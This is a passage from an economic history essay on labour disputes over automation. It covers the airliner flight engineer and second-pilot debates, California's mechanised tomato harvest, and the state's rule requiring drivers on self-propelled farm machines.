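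The employers and the watchmen's union reached a tentative agreement on 21 November, which union members still had to ratify. The employers' offer, made public a few days earlier, would have raised average earnings for full-time watchmen from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000, according to Reuters' *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026). Machines already read the trucks' details at these gates, but the ports still cannot run without people to decide which trucks go through.

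## The third and the second pilot in airliner cockpits

Since the 1930s, rules have fixed how many crew an airliner needs, as the Atlantic dock contract of 2025 does for yard crane operators. A regulator sets the minimum crew when it approves an aircraft's design, and a union can bargain for a larger one. From the 1940s to 1981 American airlines, manufacturers and unions disputed whether an airliner needed a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Manufacturers now want to let one of the two remaining pilots sleep while the other flies alone, which they see as a possible step towards one pilot for the whole flight.

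### What the flight engineer did

Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some of its aircraft in 1933 to make repairs in flight or at remote landing places. In 1935 it gave a flight engineer his own station on its Clipper flying boats. Engineers also controlled engine power and monitored fuel consumption. According to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), airlines told federal regulators in 1947 that domestic flights no longer needed any of these duties. The pilots' and engineers' unions answered that a third person helped with growing traffic, constant radio work and the complexity of four-engine aircraft.

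In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US aviation regulator, required a flight engineer on every airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds, about 36 tonnes. Weight was easy to measure but only a rough guide to how busy a crew would be. The rule covered the DC-6, which Douglas had designed for a cockpit crew of two.

Since somebody had to sit in the third seat, the unions fought over who it would be. In 1958 both unions threatened to stop work at Eastern Air Lines, so the President appointed two emergency boards with the same three members. Cole, Wallen and Whiting (1958) found in *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* that 109 of Eastern's 192 aircraft came under the 80,000-pound rule and that the airline employed about 600 flight engineers. The Flight Engineers' International Association wanted engineers to have mechanical qualifications beyond those the regulator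 required. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted them to be qualified pilots, which the engineers saw as an attempt to take their jobs. Cole and his colleagues judged the dispute to be mainly between two groups of employees. In 1961 federal mediators decided in favour of the pilots at one airline, which set off labour disputes at others.

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had taken over safety regulation, replaced the weight limit with a workload test. A manufacturer now had to show that its proposed crew could control the flight path, navigate, avoid collisions and manage the aircraft's systems in the conditions expected in service, so automating a task strengthened the case for a smaller crew.

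Douglas used the new test for its DC-9 that same year. The company placed every flight control within reach of either pilot, put every indicator and the panel of warning lights where either could see them, and simplified the systems behind them. The FAA judged that ten changes on a later version, the DC-9-80, reduced the pilots' workload compared with the previous model. Nine eliminated functions the pilots had performed, and the tenth combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and related systems under a pair of digital computers, either of which could do the whole job. For its 757 and 767, Boeing planned electronic displays and systems that would run and monitor themselves, which it said would be more reliable than a third crew member. ALPA replied that much of the engineer's work would pass to the two pilots.

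### Three people in a cockpit designed for two

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967. United Airlines received its first one in February 1968 but flew the type with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Union policy demanded a three-person crew on every new jet, however many engines it had. Freeze, in *Aviation's Safeguard*, published in ALPA's magazine, says that Boeing required three people on the early 737s, partly because of this policy. The certification history compiled by McLucas and colleagues contradicts that account. Labour contracts and arbitration awards required the third person, although the aircraft needed only two.

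United and the union ran a long evaluation of the 737 with crews of two and three. Federal arbitrators then found that two people should ultimately be enough but that a third would contribute to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 they ordered three-person crews on United's 737s for the length of the next contract. The award bound only United, but it influenced Western, Wien and Frontier to accept crews of three.

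In most automation disputes the firm must buy a machine before it can save any labour, but here the airline had already bought the automation with the aircraft. In the terms of the adoption test, the extra capital cost K was close to zero and the yearly saving S was the third person's pay. The only obstacle was the cost of conflict, C. There is no published figure for what United lost by keeping the third seat filled, but the 737 was almost certainly cheaper to fly with two.

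Other airlines' behaviour supports that view. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly its 737s with two people because it operated in light traffic and good weather in Hawaii. Frontier's pilots gave up the third position in their 1976 contract. Wien's management decided to drop it in 1977 and endured a strike until 1979, when a presidential board got both sides to accept two-person crews. By then only United and Western still flew the 737 with three. Airlines had also been flying the DC-9 with two since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 two-person jets made 42% of scheduled passenger departures in the United States. The union therefore had much more bargaining power at particular airlines than across the industry. Awards and contracts expired, so ALPA had to win the third seat again every few years, while rival airlines showed that they could do without it.

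### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, for two pilots. Its test programme included more than 1,000 flight hours, and FAA staff took part in 40% of them. To test whether two pilots were enough, Douglas and FAA pilots flew a simulated airline service for three days at a time, through busy airspace by day and night, with equipment failures and a staged pilot collapse. All the evaluators judged that two people could operate the aircraft safely. ALPA pointed out that the pilots had made numerous errors even though the workload was low, and asked how many they would make under pressure.

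The union threatened a national walkout for 2 March 1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported that the government averted it with an agreement that led to a presidential task force. President Reagan appointed its three members on 5 March and gave them 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the jets that would follow it. John McLucas, the chairman, had run the FAA and the Air Force. Fred Drinkwater was head of aircraft operations at a NASA research centre and had long flown large jets, and Howard Leaf was the Air Force's inspector general. None of them worked for an airline or a union, but McLucas was reviewing a decision by the FAA, his former agency.

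The members held ten days of hearings, flew as observers on dozens of flights and borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force. Those experts examined 230 accidents on American scheduled passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. They classified 74 as crew-related because investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| US scheduled passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
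|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. The last row favours three-person crews because their flights lasted about twice as long, which spreads the risk of each take-off and landing over more hours. McLucas and colleagues also compared 737s flown by two people with 737s flown by three and found no significant difference.

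The task force treated both sides' studies sceptically. Boeing claimed that two-person jets had the better record worldwide, but the task force found that crew size had rarely played any visible part in the accidents. An FAA study had found a lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the task force applied the FAA's own criteria for excluding irrelevant accidents more consistently, it excluded another 50 and the advantage disappeared.

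Some evidence supported the union. In voluntary reports to a NASA database, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. When three-person crews reported a near miss that they had noticed in time to avoid, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and the analysts often had to guess the crew size. Voluntary reports to the FAA showed a higher rate of near misses for three-person crews, at 25 per million departures compared with 15 for two-person crews.

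ALPA wanted the FAA to compare two- and three-person crews in a simulator that reproduced whole flights. McLucas and his colleagues rejected a requirement to test every new aircraft with crews of both sizes because they thought no practical experiment could reliably isolate the effect of crew size from those of training, procedures, personality and cockpit design. They also accepted that the standard workload analysis, which compares the time that tasks take with the time available, did not measure mental effort.

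The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement reported on 2 July 1981 that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It found that the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 could also potentially operate with two. It recommended that the FAA improve its workload tests and add working airline pilots to its certification teams. It also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

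United stopped flying its 737s with three people that year. Boeing had prepared for either outcome by planning to certify the 767 for three people in July 1982 and for two in February 1983. The first aircraft would have had an engineer's station, and Boeing would have had to modify them for any airline that wanted two-person crews from the start. Eastern, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep the third position, according to Key.Aero. By the time of the report, however, Boeing planned to certify the 757 for two. Two pilots then became the norm across the industry.

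### Where the saving from a lone pilot would come from

European rules require at least two pilots on passenger jets in commercial service. Limits on working hours mean the longest flights carry a third or fourth, so pilots can take turns to rest. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one of two pilots would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. If regulators counted that time as rest when applying the limits, two people could fly routes that now need three. Single-pilot operations would leave one person in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

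*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes the gain from the cruise proposal as a longer flight time with a crew of two, but does not estimate its monetary value. To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose an aircraft flies 4,500 hours a year on routes that need three pilots, and each pilot costs the airline $250 per flight hour. Removing one pilot would save about $1.1 million a year. Over 20 years at 8% interest, that is worth about $11 million per aircraft today, which could cover a considerable investment in cockpit equipment.

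The saving disappears if the limits on working hours stay as they are. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found no sign that regulators intended to relax them, and therefore expected no economic benefit at present. Airlines would still have to pay for new automation, procedures and training. The business case for a lone pilot in cruise depends on regulators both accepting the practice as safe and relaxing the limits that guard against fatigue.

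### What the European study tested

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the study after aircraft manufacturers approached it about the two proposals. Researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre had to decide whether a lone pilot in cruise could offer an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the whole operation would be at least as safe as today's flights with two pilots. They reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other used an A350 simulator to present lone pilots with system failures and a medical emergency in the cabin.

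The researchers had already described how two pilots handle normal flight and a range of emergencies. They then repeated these scenarios with one pilot at the controls and the other in bed. The simulated rest period lasted 150 minutes, including time for the resting pilot to wake, recover and receive a briefing.

The hardest problem was pilot incapacitation. A 1971 simulation study found that a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues used that as the standard a monitoring system would have to meet. Cameras and sensors could not yet do so, especially when a pilot was confused or drowsy but still conscious. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they would notice a problem later than a colleague in the next seat, and many cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

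*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), the companion report on flying with a single pilot throughout the flight, cites American accident data for 1980 to 1989. Pilots on scheduled airlines became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Charter aircraft are smaller and differ in other ways, but it is hard to see what besides the second pilot could explain so complete a contrast.

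Fatigue made the problem worse. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the lone segment, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The colleague in bed would not be ready to take over immediately, since earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking (sleep inertia) can last up to 35 minutes. In the experiment, however, crews who had just ended a rest period early handled an engine fire as well as other crews did, although few pilots took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. In the A350 simulator, most participants found it hard to follow a rule that the woken pilot must wait before taking part, particularly when that pilot was the captain.

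A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. During the simulated medical emergency, one participant chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the pilots noticed the error only when the other one returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but nobody had found a substitute for a second person's judgement across the whole range of decisions.

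The remaining difficulties included ordinary ones such as toilet breaks. A healthy pilot goes a little over two hours between them, which is less than the planned solo segment, and the lone pilot cannot leave the seat. At 35,000 feet, a sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

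Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety could not currently be demonstrated. They did not quantify any added danger from flying alone in cruise. The simulator samples were small, and the manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not assess how well those systems would work.

The conclusion for a whole flight with one pilot was more discouraging. If the pilot collapsed near the ground, the aircraft would have to detect it almost instantly and then land itself or abandon the take-off. It would therefore have to be able to fly almost autonomously, with a person aboard mainly to make decisions in unforeseen circumstances. A pilot on the ground could help instead, but the link would have to be secure and reliable. Giving each flight its own ground pilot would save nothing, because each aircraft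 would still need two pilots.

### The regulator's order of work and the campaign for two pilots

EASA accepted the finding and changed the order of its work. It wants manufacturers to develop what it calls a smart cockpit, with functions that reduce workload, systems that monitor the crew's performance and alertness and detect incapacitation, and a way to prevent security threats. Airlines would first use this equipment in normal flights with two pilots. The agency would consider new ways of staffing the cockpit only if that experience showed a safety benefit. For now, the regulator has redirected technology that manufacturers proposed as a substitute for the second pilot toward helping both pilots.

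Unions are trying to make the requirement for two pilots permanent. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign, "Safety Starts with 2", on 6 December 2026, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. ALPA and the international pilots' federation lead the campaign, and the ITF brings in cabin crew, air traffic controllers, engineers and ground staff. The ITF is acting on an October 2024 resolution that opposes letting one pilot fly alone during cruise and any later cut in crew requirements. The resolution makes no exception for equipment that proves as safe as a second pilot. ALPA had been more flexible about the flight engineer, conceding in 1981 that the third crew member might one day become unnecessary.

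American pilots have also lobbied Congress. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a provision to fund research into cargo flights with one pilot aboard or a pilot on the ground. Freeze writes that ALPA's members and supporters sent more than 5,000 messages in 48 hours and that Congress then dropped the provision. This is the union's own account, but the final law did not include the provision.

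In September 2026 the FAA rescinded exemptions that let suitably trained pilots fly some Cessna Citation 500 series aircraft alone. The series includes versions certified under the rules for small aeroplanes, which one pilot may fly with the right equipment, and versions certified under airliner rules, which need two pilots. The FAA had granted exemptions for the two-pilot versions since 1984. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) cited safety concerns and widespread failure to comply with the exemptions' conditions, and told the pilots concerned to stop flying these versions alone. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) put the number of aircraft affected at roughly 1,250.

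Operators objected at once. Two groups representing business aviation and Citation pilots asked the FAA to release its data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*), then asked for a 90-day delay and a joint working group (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). In October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that extra training and changes to the aircraft could be worth considering (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*). He conceded that the decision had looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data, and he agreed to keep talking (AIN, 2026, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*). The reversal may therefore turn out to be partial.

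### Safety evidence, union power and the burden of proof

Safety evidence explains the outcome of the flight engineer dispute better than its timing. Aloha flew its 737s with two people from 1971, United used three until 1981, and accident rates for two- and three-person crews did not differ significantly. The airlines differed in their contracts, arbitration awards and willingness to face a strike. Union power accounts for most of the delay of about 13 years at United. ALPA could not extend the delay indefinitely, because it had defended the third seat on grounds of safety, not employment, and its strike threat led to an independent safety inquiry that rejected its main argument.

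Union power explains less about the second pilot. The European rule requiring two pilots was already in place when the manufacturers approached EASA, and no airline has had to buy out the second pilot's job. Unions did affect how the researchers communicated. Ferraiuolo reports that the subject was so sensitive, especially among professional associations and unions, that the researchers stopped promoting the project's website, opened no LinkedIn account and stayed away from public conferences. Pilots' associations advised the project, as did Airbus, Embraer and Dassault. The pilots who answered the survey had jobs to protect, so their views on boredom and loneliness deserve some caution. The main obstacles, such as the time it takes to notice that a pilot has collapsed or how many seconds a pilot stays conscious after the cabin loses pressure, do not depend on their opinions.

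The two inquiries also assigned the burden of proof differently. In 1981 a manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew was sufficient, and the FAA believed the law obliged it to approve any design that met the minimum standards. It did not think it could make Douglas compare the DC-9-80 with a three-person version. Once a two-person crew had been approved, anyone who wanted a third crew member had to show that the third added safety. McLucas and colleagues described the overall data as contradictory in some cases and inconclusive in others, which was not enough to justify a third crew member. The European researchers had to ask whether one pilot would be as safe as two, so an inconclusive answer meant keeping the second pilot.

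The flight engineer might have stayed much longer if the FAA had required proof that two people were as safe as three, because the task force doubted that any feasible experiment could measure the difference. But the burden of proof does not fully explain why airliners lost the engineer and kept the second pilot. After the engineer was removed, one pilot could still land the aircraft if the other collapsed. A lone pilot would have no such backup, so a cautious regulator might have refused to remove the second pilot whichever side had to prove its case.

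It would take a very long time to show from accident statistics alone that a new way of flying meets the European standard. If a regulator required a fatal accident rate below one in ten million flights, airlines would need about 30 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they had met it. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no accident in n flights is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures by 1981 because the FAA had allowed them to start in the 1960s. Airlines cannot build a comparable record for lone pilots on large airliners until a regulator permits the flights. They can build a record for the equipment sooner by using it with two pilots aboard, which is why the order of EASA's work matters.

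The burden of proof also determines whose case is weakened by missing information, so a company that must prove its machine safe has a reason to disclose how it works. In 1981 ALPA complained that it had too little access to the designs of the 757 and 767 to analyse them properly, which weakened the union's case. In 2025 the manufacturers weakened their own case by withholding details of their systems.

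The Citation exemptions show how hard it can be to bring back a second pilot once regulators have allowed flights without one. In 1984 the FAA told worried commenters that no data specifically showed a loss of safety when one pilot flew, and it expected the exemptions to supply data for later rules. It withdrew them 42 years later. By then pilots and owners relied on flying alone, and they demanded evidence for bringing the second pilot back.

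Europe has approved several small jets, including the HondaJet and the Pilatus PC-24, to fly with one pilot if they have a working autopilot and other specified equipment. Manufacturers and owners want to do without a second pilot where the rules allow it, so the idea has commercial value. Regulators accept more risk in small aircraft partly because an accident kills fewer people, and for that reason Rutten and colleagues reject simply extending the small-jet rules to airliners.

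Unlike Frontier's pilots, who bargained away the third seat, EASA cannot bargain away the second. But its requirement for a second pilot protects the job only as long as that pilot contributes to safety, and the equipment EASA wants in today's cockpits could eventually provide the proof that a second pilot is unnecessary.

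## Tomato harvesters and driverless tractors in California

In the 1960s California growers used machines to replace almost everyone who picked tomatoes for canning, and critics went to court only after the jobs were gone. In 1977 the state's workplace-safety regulator required a driver at the controls of self-propelled farm machines. Manufacturers have been trying since 2018 to change that rule so that farms can use driverless tractors.

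### A tomato bred for a machine

People picking tomatoes by hand can take the ripe fruit and come back later for the rest, but a mechanical harvester cuts the whole plant, lifts it and shakes off the fruit, so it can harvest each plant only once. The tomatoes grown in the 1940s ripened over several weeks and bruised easily. Mechanical harvesting required tomatoes that ripened at about the same time, came off the vine when shaken and survived the handling.

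The University of California's campus at Davis worked on the tomato plant and the harvester together. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder, and Coby Lorenzen, an agricultural engineer, began the work in 1949, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016). In the late 1950s another Davis engineer added a device that separated the fruit from the vine. By 1960 the university had patented the new tomato, and Blackwelder, a California manufacturer, had agreed to build the harvester. Neither the tomato nor the harvester was worth much without the other, so a seed company or an equipment maker working alone would have had little reason to start.

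Growers bought few harvesters at first. The first three columns below come from *Contradictory Impacts*, The Henry Ford museum's history of the harvester. The last column is the share of the crop harvested by machine divided by the number of machines.

| Year | Harvesters in California | Share of tomato crop picked by machine | Share per harvester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1965 | 250 | 20% | 0.08% |
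| 1966 | 512 | 70% | 0.14% |
| 1970 | – | 99.9% | – |

Vegetable Growers News reports the same pattern with slightly different numbers. In 1965, 232 machines picked about 25% of the crop, and by 1970 machines picked 95%.

The usual explanation for the slow start is cheap labour. Under the Bracero programme, an agreement between the United States and Mexico, growers could hire Mexican men on seasonal contracts. The programme ended at the close of 1964, and the share of the crop picked by machine more than tripled between the 1965 and 1966 harvests. But the last column of the table suggests that the early machines were also poor. A harvester in 1966 picked about seven times as large a share of the crop as one in 1961. The yearly saving S in the adoption test was low in 1961 both because wages were low and because each machine picked little.

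### The end of the Bracero programme as a natural experiment

The government excluded the braceros to raise the wages and employment of American farm workers. Some states had relied heavily on braceros and others had not, so the exclusion amounted to a natural experiment, changing conditions in some states and leaving others nearly untouched. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) used it to test whether shrinking the workforce by almost half a million people raised pay. They measured each state's exposure to the exclusion and calculated how much farm wages should have risen if growers had kept the same crops and methods.

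The predicted rise did not happen. In the working-paper version, Clemens and colleagues statistically rejected it, and they could not reject that the exclusion had no effect on farm wages or employment. The second result does not show that the effect was zero. Their explanation is that growers adopted methods that needed less labour and changed which crops they grew.

Growers had reason to buy labour-saving machines even if wages did not rise, because they would have had to pay more to replace the braceros with other workers. The harvester let them avoid paying that higher wage, which would have kept actual wages down. The policy's supporters had assumed that American workers would get the braceros' jobs, but in canning tomatoes the jobs went to machines.

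Mechanisation came later in regions farther from the Mexican border. In *Agricultural Research and Social Conflict*, John Vandermeer (1981), a biologist who worked with a farm labour union, used California's experience as a warning for the Midwest, where machines were still the focus of conflict in the tomato fields more than ten years after California had finished the change. One would expect this delay if labour supply set the pace, although soils, weather and farm sizes also differ between the regions.

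The tomato harvester therefore fits economic determinism better than most of the nine disputes do. A decision about immigration affected when growers bought the machine, but once it worked well and pickers were scarce, nothing prevented its adoption, which took about five years.

### Gains that could have paid for the losses

Soon after growers adopted the tomato harvester, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* that the gross social return on all the public and private research behind it was around 1,000%. This counts the gains to everyone, including growers, canneries and shoppers, but leaves out the wages that pickers lost. When Schmitz and Seckler allowed for full compensation of those wages, the return was still highly favourable. The figure measures the return on research spending, not what an individual grower earned by buying a machine.

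Nobody paid the compensation. Schmitz and Seckler attribute this to the pickers being unorganised and so never demanding it. California's longshoremen won their buy-out in the same decade because they could close the ports. A ripe tomato crop spoils quickly, so pickers who acted together might have had some power at harvest time. Without a union, the cost of conflict C was close to zero, and growers had no organisation to negotiate a buy-out with.

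Mechanisation hurt growers as well as pickers. Harvesters were expensive, which favoured large farms, and FERN, a non-profit news organisation covering food and farming, reports that mechanisation soon displaced 80% of the state's tomato growers. *No Hands Touch the Land*, an article in the left-wing scientists' magazine Science for the People, cites the Berkeley agricultural economist William Metzler, who reported that mechanisation shortened farm workers' working year and that many farm families came to depend on welfare for part of the year.

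California's tomato acreage more than doubled, from 130,000 acres in 1960 to 270,000 in 1977. According to one account that FERN cites, the harvester kept production in California that would otherwise have moved to Mexico. Florida's growers of fresh winter tomatoes relied on hand-picking, and their share of the American market fell from about 57% in 1963–64 to 39% in 1970–71. Some of the picking jobs that machines replaced in California might therefore have left the country anyway. Economists also had trouble working out who kept the savings, because a few canneries bought most of the crop under contract and could hold down the price they paid to growers.

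### The lawsuit and the retreat of public research

In 1979 California Rural Legal Assistance, a legal aid organisation, sued the university on behalf of farm workers and a group that campaigned for small farms. The plaintiffs relied on the Hatch Act of 1887, under which the federal government helps pay for agricultural research in each state. They argued that Congress had meant the money to help small farmers and rural communities, and that the university had spent it on machines that helped large growers. Science for the People put the university's agricultural research budget at $50 million a year, and federal and state spending on farm research nationwide exceeded $1 billion.

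In 1987 a trial judge ruled for the plaintiffs and ordered the university to set up a procedure for checking that its federally funded research served the people the act was meant to help. In 1989 a state appeal court reversed the ruling, finding that the act required no such procedure. The suit came too late to affect the tomato harvester, which had already been picking nearly the whole crop for nine years when the suit was filed. But it threatened the next generation of machines by subjecting a university's choice of projects to review by a judge.

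Around the end of 1979, Bob Bergland, President Carter's agriculture secretary, said he would not spend federal money on research that replaced farm workers with machines. His refusal lasted little more than a year, until he left office in January 1981. Public research on harvesting fruit and vegetables by machine nevertheless shrank in the 1980s, and Congress did not make mechanising these crops a priority again until the 2008 farm bill. The lawsuit probably contributed to this decline, since it made such projects a legal and political risk for university administrators even while they were winning in court. It also redirected some money, and FERN credits it with leading to public funding for local food programmes and later for sustainable farming.

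### Why people still pick many crops by hand

The evidence suggests that people still pick strawberries and lettuce mostly because the work is technically difficult to automate, although it does not rule out some effect from policy. For the lawsuit and Bergland's refusal to be the explanation, two modest obstacles would have to have held back a whole class of machines for more than 40 years.

The end of the Bracero programme put pressure on growers of every crop that had used its workers, but only some of those growers had a machine they could use instead. Growers of canning tomatoes switched to machine harvesting in about five years. Others could change their crop mix, as Clemens and colleagues found growers did, or find other workers. This happened years before anyone sued the university.

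Machines took over the harvest of tomatoes for canning, where a few bruises matter little because the cannery crushes or peels the fruit. But fresh tomatoes have to look good in a shop, and pickers usually go over the same plants more than once. By the early 1970s economists in Florida were studying both machines that would harvest fresh tomatoes in a single pass and how high the minimum wage would have to go before growers bought them. Florida's growers still pick fresh tomatoes by hand.

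People also pick strawberries by hand in Europe and Japan, where neither Bergland nor the California courts had any influence. Private investment has not solved the problem either. In September 2026 Monterey County NOW's *Crop robotics is growing fast, but many U.S. companies are stuck* reported that more than 400 companies were making crop robots and that the difficulty of harvesting was one of the things slowing their growth.

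Policy may still have delayed automation. Hanna and Lorenzen's project took more than ten years and worked because one institution redesigned the plant as well as the machine. Public money had paid for this kind of research, which private firms tend to neglect. Cheap migrant labour also continued to reach California after 1964, mostly outside any official programme, and kept the savings from picking machines low. Nobody knows which machines the lost research would have produced, but the immigration policy that supplied the labour probably delayed automation more than the research policy did.

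### A driver at the controls

California's rule on driverless farm machines, section 3441(b) of its safety orders for industry, requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The state's Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA) enforces the rule. A separate body, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, writes such rules and decides whether to change them.

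Agri-Pulse, a farm-policy news service, says the regulator wanted to prevent tractor rollovers and to stop workers jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed or injured people. Another Agri-Pulse report describes the rule as a ban on driverless tomato harvesters, which would link it directly to the machine from Davis, but the rule's wording covers far more than harvesters. One exception shows that the drafters were worried about moving machines with nobody close enough to stop them. An operator may walk beside a machine that follows a furrow if it goes no faster than two miles an hour, the controls are within ten feet, and the operator has a good view of its path and of any workers nearby.

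For about 40 years the rule placed almost no burden on farmers, because no tractor could drive itself. It began to hinder automation only when manufacturers had driverless machines to sell. In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned the board to let an operator run automated machines from elsewhere, provided that the farm followed the manufacturer's instructions.

Cal/OSHA opposed the petition in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2019), arguing that collision-avoidance systems were not yet good enough to protect people working near the machines in all likely conditions, and that there were too few data to show otherwise. Kernazitskas (2019), writing for the staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board in *Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Evaluation*, agreed that a manufacturer's manual might not protect workers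 adequately but recommended an advisory committee to work out a better rule. He pointed out that the existing rule fitted some new machines badly. For example, an orchard sprayer made in Kingsburg, California, had no driving position, and one person could supervise up to ten of them through cameras. The board denied the petition on 16 May 2019.

Monarch Tractor, a California company, tried again in December 2021 with much more specific terms. Its tractors would first work for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator aboard. They would then work another 500 hours, spread over all four seasons, with nobody aboard, while a remote operator on the site received an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. Any accident, injury or close call would stop a tractor design from advancing. Each tractor would have emergency stop buttons on both sides and at the rear, stay inside a set boundary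 and stop before anyone came within seven feet.

Monarch's two stages total about 1,000 hours. By the arithmetic used earlier for aircraft accidents, a clean record over that time shows with 95% confidence only that trouble occurs less than about once in 330 hours, which a busy tractor can work in a few months. Monarch would also have counted close calls, which are much more common than injuries and would have revealed a bad design sooner, but the test could not have shown that a driverless tractor was as safe as one with a driver. Cal/OSHA asked for equivalent safety and said the existing data set was too small to establish it.

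The board rejected the petition in June 2022 by four votes to three (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). Several members also objected that Monarch had run its trial without involving farmworker unions or labour advocates, according to Agri-Pulse, and the board's chair said that worker representatives had to be involved at some point. The next year, the board also refused farm groups' request for an advisory committee. Agri-Pulse reported that members complained that manufacturers had no safety data specific to California, and that they repeated union questions about what would happen if a tractor lost its connection, a sensor broke or a hacker took control.

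### A trial that could not supply the evidence

The board treated the shortage of data as the main problem in both of its decisions, and in 2022 it said a trial already under way would help fill the gap. For that trial, Cal/OSHA had given two northern California employers a temporary exemption from the rule (an experimental variance) in August 2021, allowing them to run Monarch's tractors for up to five years. Agri-Pulse reported that Cal/OSHA's new chief, Debra Lee, dismissed the results in 2024 because no workers had been in the fields while the tractors were running, so three years of operation had produced no evidence about the danger to people nearby.

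A tractor maker could run its automatic system around workers with a driver in the seat and record each time the driver had to step in. This would follow the order of work that Europe's aviation regulator chose for lone pilots. Monarch did a version of this in its first stage. California's rule already permits it, because the rule requires an operator at the controls but does not prohibit the software from steering.

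In August 2024 Lee issued a memorandum saying that farms may run driverless machines where no people are present, because a field without employees is not a workplace under Cal/OSHA's authority. She also favoured letting machines work near people if they weighed less than 500 pounds, had less than 20 horsepower and had a top speed of two miles an hour. Joseph Alioto, whom Governor Newsom had made chair of the board that June, objected that this would be pointless because so few farm vehicles would qualify. In November 2024 the board set up the advisory committee it had previously refused.

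The committee brought together growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators, and met three times, once for a field demonstration in Salinas. According to Agri-Pulse, it found almost no injury data on driverless tractors from any country, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary ones. In late 2025 the board's staff set out four options:

- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near people
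- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, as California does for driverless cars
- require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before sale, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses
- make no new rule for now

Farm groups disliked all three options for a new rule. The winegrape growers' association said hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA, and an investor argued that start-ups raising money for 18 months at a time could not wait a year for a permit. Agtonomy, a California company that makes software for driverless farm vehicles, preferred no new rule. Alioto said the board would not decide soon. In spring 2026 Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* still listed the committee's last meeting as August 2025 and its next step as undetermined.

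### Safety, jobs and the bill of 2026

Unions have argued mainly on safety grounds because the board can act on those. Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* notes that job losses are outside Cal/OSHA's authority. Some of the safety concerns are as much about working conditions as collisions. Eric Berg of Cal/OSHA, who wrote the 2019 evaluation, said in 2024 that the machines would set the pace and push people to work faster, causing more heat illness and strain injuries. The California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, a sister organisation of the legal aid group that sued the university in 1979, warned that dust, mud or branches could block or damage a tractor's sensors.

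Farm groups answer that the present rule is dangerous too. Rollovers are the leading cause of fatal farm accidents, and no driver is at risk when a driverless tractor overturns. Machines that spray by themselves also keep people away from pesticides. Coryell (2026) reported in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* that organic growers can fight vine disease with machines that shine ultraviolet lamps on the plants instead of spraying, but that the state rule requires a person to direct them.

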